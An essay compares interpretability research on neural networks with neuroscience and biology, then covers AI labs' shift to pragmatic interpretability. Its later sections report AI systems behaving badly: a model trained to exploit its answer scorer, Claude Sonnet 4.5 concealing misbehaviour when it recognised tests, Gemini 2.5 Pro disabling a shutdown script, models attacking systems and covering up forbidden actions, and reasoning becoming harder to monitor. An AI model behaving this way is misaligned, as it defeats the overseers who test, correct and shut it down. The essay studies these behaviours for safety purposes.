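Neural networks already come with such a language, since the weights and equations specify everything the network does. The radio argument therefore applies only partly to interpretability. The remaining difficulty is that a list of weights doesn't identify any parts, whereas a radio's diagram labels parts that an engineer knows how to think about, such as an amplifier or a tuner.

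### Removing transistors from a game console's chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the experiment on something more complicated than a radio. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The reconstruction was accurate enough for the simulation to run real games, and the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording then applied popular neuroscience methods to see whether they would recover what computer engineers know about the chip.

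For the lesion study, the counterpart of a knockout, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Each of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games when disabled. A neuroscientist with only these results might conclude that some transistors were specifically responsible for *Donkey Kong*.

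The microprocessor contains no transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose that *Donkey Kong* is the only game tested that shifts a number one place to the left. Disabling the transistors needed for shifting would then stop only that game in the test, but it would also stop many untested games.

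An algorithm used the chip's complete wiring diagram to sort its transistors into several types by their connections. Some of these types corresponded to real roles, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups revealed little about how it fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Starting a game involves so many operations that a failure reveals little about any of them. Interpretability researchers usually do something closer to the single-operation test. When they patch activity between a sentence about the Louvre and one about the Colosseum, nearly everything except the landmark stays the same.

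The chip also differs from a language model in that the instructions for *Donkey Kong* are on the game cartridge, so no transistor could be specific to that game. A language model's weights contain its knowledge as well as its general machinery, so a feature for Texas is at least possible, and changing that feature did change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The experiment is therefore a good reason to be cautious about removing single parts and observing the effect on broad behaviours, but it is weak evidence that networks have no specialised parts.

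### Trying the methods where the answer is known

Jonas and Kording mainly recommended testing methods first on systems that people already understand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) did this with an algorithm that removes connections one at a time. The test used a task that other researchers had analysed by hand, in which GPT-2 small predicts an end year for a war that is later than its start year. The algorithm kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections, all of which the earlier researchers had identified. This is encouraging, though the "known" answer was also a human interpretation based on similar experiments.

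The answer is more certain for a network with random weights, because it hasn't learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of methods that produced plausible explanations for such networks, including probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to give positive results by chance.

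A random network still computes something, so a description of its calculations can be accurate, but it is a mistake to claim that the network learned those calculations. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. With full access, these controls take little effort, but researchers still have to run them.

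For the test closest to safety work, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Access clearly helped, but the successful teams used several kinds of evidence, including the training data, so the result doesn't show how much they gained from looking inside the model.

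### Bacteria with a complete parts list

Biologists have also come close to full access in one respect, since they know the entire genome of many organisms. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has one of the smallest of these genomes, with 525 genes. The simulation divides the cell's work into 28 processes, such as transcription and metabolism, each with its own model. It runs every model for one simulated second, combines their effects on the cell's molecules, and repeats until the cell divides.

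The group disabled each gene in the simulation and predicted whether the cell would survive. The predictions agreed with experiments 79 percent of the time. *Essential genes of a minimal bacterium* (Glass et al., 2006) had concluded that 382 of the 482 protein-coding genes were essential, so guessing "essential" for every one of them would also have been right 79 percent of the time. That makes the simulation's accuracy less impressive, although the simulation did distinguish essential from non-essential genes far better than chance.

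The model's errors were useful. In *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model* (2013), Sanghvi and colleagues compared its predicted growth rates with new measurements from mutants that survived. Where predictions and measurements differed, they used the model to work out which enzyme's assumed speed was probably wrong, and confirmed some of the corrections in the laboratory.

A later model of *E. coli*, by Macklin and colleagues (2020), covered 43 percent of the genes whose functions were well established. When the group combined decades of published measurements in one simulation, they found inconsistencies. According to the measurements, a cell's ribosomes and RNA-making enzymes could not produce enough protein and RNA for it to grow as fast as real cells do. Interpretability researchers don't have this problem, because they don't need to combine measurements from different laboratories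 to learn a network's weights.

Interpretability researchers do have the problem that biologists met when they tried to build the smallest possible cell. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison et al., 2016) reports that the team's first genome, designed mostly from existing knowledge of molecular biology, didn't produce a living cell. The team then disrupted genes at random to learn which ones the cell needed, and found that they had left out many that were important for growth, though not strictly essential. After three rounds of design and testing, they had a cell with 473 genes, but they didn't know what 149 of those genes did.

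The researchers had chosen and synthesised the whole genome, and could grow the cell and remove any gene, but they still did not know what nearly a third of the genes did. Later work, much of it on a slightly larger version with 493 genes, reduced the number of genes with unknown functions to around 90.

The larger version exists because the minimal cells grew into odd shapes and sizes. *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell* (Pelletier et al., 2021) reports that putting back 19 genes restored normal division, and that seven of these were needed together. Two were known division genes, but nobody knew exactly what the other five did. Pelletier's group repaired the cell before they could explain why the repair worked, much as interpretability researchers can sometimes correct a model's behaviour by changing activity they only partly understand.

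### Predicting what a gene change will do

Another approach is to train a neural network on data from millions of cells to predict what happens when a gene's activity changes, without trying to explain why. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* by comparing seven deep-learning models, including Geneformer, with very simple methods.

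One test used data from cells in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models could learn from all the single changes and half the pairs, then had to predict the effects of the other half. The simple method added the single effects. If raising gene A increases a third gene's activity by 2 units, and raising gene B lowers that third gene's activity by 0.5, the method predicts that raising both will increase it by 1.5.

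None of the deep-learning models did better than this addition. Addition can't predict interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum, but the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a rule that predicted no change. They also didn't consistently beat simple linear methods for genes whose effects they had never seen.

Later work is more encouraging. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) argued that common scoring methods give too high a score to a model that always predicts the average response, because most genes hardly react to most changes. With scores that corrected for this, several deep-learning models did better than the average. The two results are compatible because the sum of two measured effects contains a lot of information about the particular gene, while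 an average contains none.

Interpretability researchers could use the same simple comparison. An explanation of how two attention heads work together should predict the effect of removing both better than adding up the effects of removing each one does. This matters most where the sum is wrong, because those cases require an explanation of how the heads interact.

### What the best-equipped teams decided

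The interpretability teams at the leading AI companies can examine models that outsiders can't, and have more computing power than almost anyone else in the field. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped these teams would develop an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

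Amodei's confidence came largely from recent work on features and circuits. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 percent of them. He also worried that models would become extremely powerful as early as 2026 or 2027, before researchers could understand them.

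By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had given up on that kind of completeness as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse-engineering as still "far out of reach" and says the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models acting in complicated environments and writing long chains of reasoning.

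Most circuit methods explain how a model produces a single token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, each chosen partly at random and then used as input for the next. A companion post by Google DeepMind explains that changing one early sentence can completely change the rest of the reasoning. One alternative is to treat sentences as the parts. Researchers let the model continue many times from just before a sentence and many times from just after it, and compare how often it reaches the right answer. If it succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts without the sentence and 90 of 100 with it, the sentence greatly affects the model's chance of answering correctly.

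An experiment at Anthropic also influenced the team. In tests for harmful behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0 percent of the time, because it had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. Researchers compared the model's activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model was working. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders had done no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of work on them.

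In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda said his team learned little in the first half of 2024, while it was trying to make autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. It learned much more once it asked what they could be used for. Autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind.

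Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, they read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. After they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team still studies the inside of the model. It works on probes that take little compute and detect harmful behaviour, on comparing a model before and after training, and on working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused. It chose these aims because it considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being "complete or precise". Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarises Nanda as believing that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The post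 is more cautious, saying that ambitious goals might succeed with more time and that some researchers should keep pursuing them.

A commenter objected that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work by the team's standards, since neither man could have predicted its uses. Another replied that most progress comes from less dramatic improvements. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. The history of BCL11A offers some support for both sides. Treating sickle cell disease by editing BCL11A depended on decades of basic research into haemoglobin, but didn't require a full explanation of how the edit works.

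Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey puts at least as much weight on urgency. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators needed to know why.

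People can often learn why a model did something by reading its written reasoning, but this reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore works on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing its causes. It also does basic research into how models think and generalise.

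One interpretability method translates internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes two models trained together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both are scored on how closely the reconstruction matches the original. Anthropic has used the method in safety tests before releasing new models. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now underlie monitors in everyday use, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

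A good reconstruction shows that the text contains the information, but the text may not mean what a person would take it to mean. Two models trained together could in principle develop a code in which a mention of rivers, for example, partly records something unrelated. Researchers can check for this by changing the activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description suggests.

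Neither company's decision proves that full decomposition is impossible. Both teams wanted results soon, and biologists working to the same timetable would have abandoned many projects that later succeeded. But these teams had almost every kind of access a biologist could want, so poor access doesn't explain their slow progress. The methods they moved towards still use that access. Subtracting a pattern of activity from Claude Sonnet 4.5 required the ability to read and change its internal state, even though it required no account of the model's parts.

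### Where biologists have it easier

Biologists can take their time because the organisms they study change slowly. The lac operon in *E. coli* still works as it did when Jacob and Monod explained it, and yeast changed little during the four years researchers spent building their collection of mutants. AI companies, by contrast, replace their leading models within months. When Wang and colleagues published their detailed account of how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John", the model was already three years old. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that models like this are so different from current ones that researchers may end up studying the older models' quirks.

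The loss is smaller if the same mechanisms appear in every new model. Induction heads appear in many language models, although their importance varies. Biologists can rely more on shared mechanisms, because living things inherit them from common ancestors. A new language model may start from random weights, in which case any similarity to the old one must come from similar data, architecture and training.

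Safety researchers also face harder questions than medical researchers often do. Vemurafenib was a success in melanoma even though about half of patients did not respond. But a company that wants to know whether its model will ever sabotage a monitoring system needs more than an explanation of what the model usually does. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day and does something seriously harmful in ten of them. An explanation that correctly accounts for 99.9 percent of the tasks would leave 1,000 unexplained, and these could include all ten harmful ones.

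Rare events are a problem for biologists too, since a few resistant cells can bring a tumour back. But unlike a tumour in a clinical trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test, so the researchers had to interfere with that recognition before they could trust the results.

### Experiments run by AI agents

Some researchers hope that AI agents will make up for the shortage of time. Cammarata wants to study networks by running experiments "at agentic scale", and Google DeepMind has suggested using agents with interpretability tools to investigate suspicious behaviour. Such agents could be expensive to run, but the DeepMind team thinks they would be cheaper than human investigators and expects them to improve.

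Agents would save the most time on routine work. A thousand of them could get through the 33 days of reading about the largest Gemma 3 model's neurons in about 48 minutes, even if each read no faster than a person. They could also repeat an old analysis on each new model as soon as it was ready, so the rapid replacement of models would be less of a problem. But they still could not test every combination of a model's parts.

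More experiments also produce more false discoveries, as the search for depression genes did. If agents test 10,000 wrong hypotheses by the same one-in-20 standard, about 500 will pass. Full access is an advantage over biology here, because running a new test takes little effort. If each hypothesis must also pass on a second independent set of prompts, about 25 of the wrong ones will survive, and after a third set, one or two will.

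Repeating an experiment removes errors that come from chance, but it doesn't correct a misinterpretation of the result. An agent could have repeated Yavuz's removal of 12 neurons on thousands of questions about capital cities and become increasingly confident that those neurons stored the answer. Only a different experiment, which copied in activity from other questions, revealed the mistake. Agents will save the most time if they can think of such experiments as well as run the ones people suggest.
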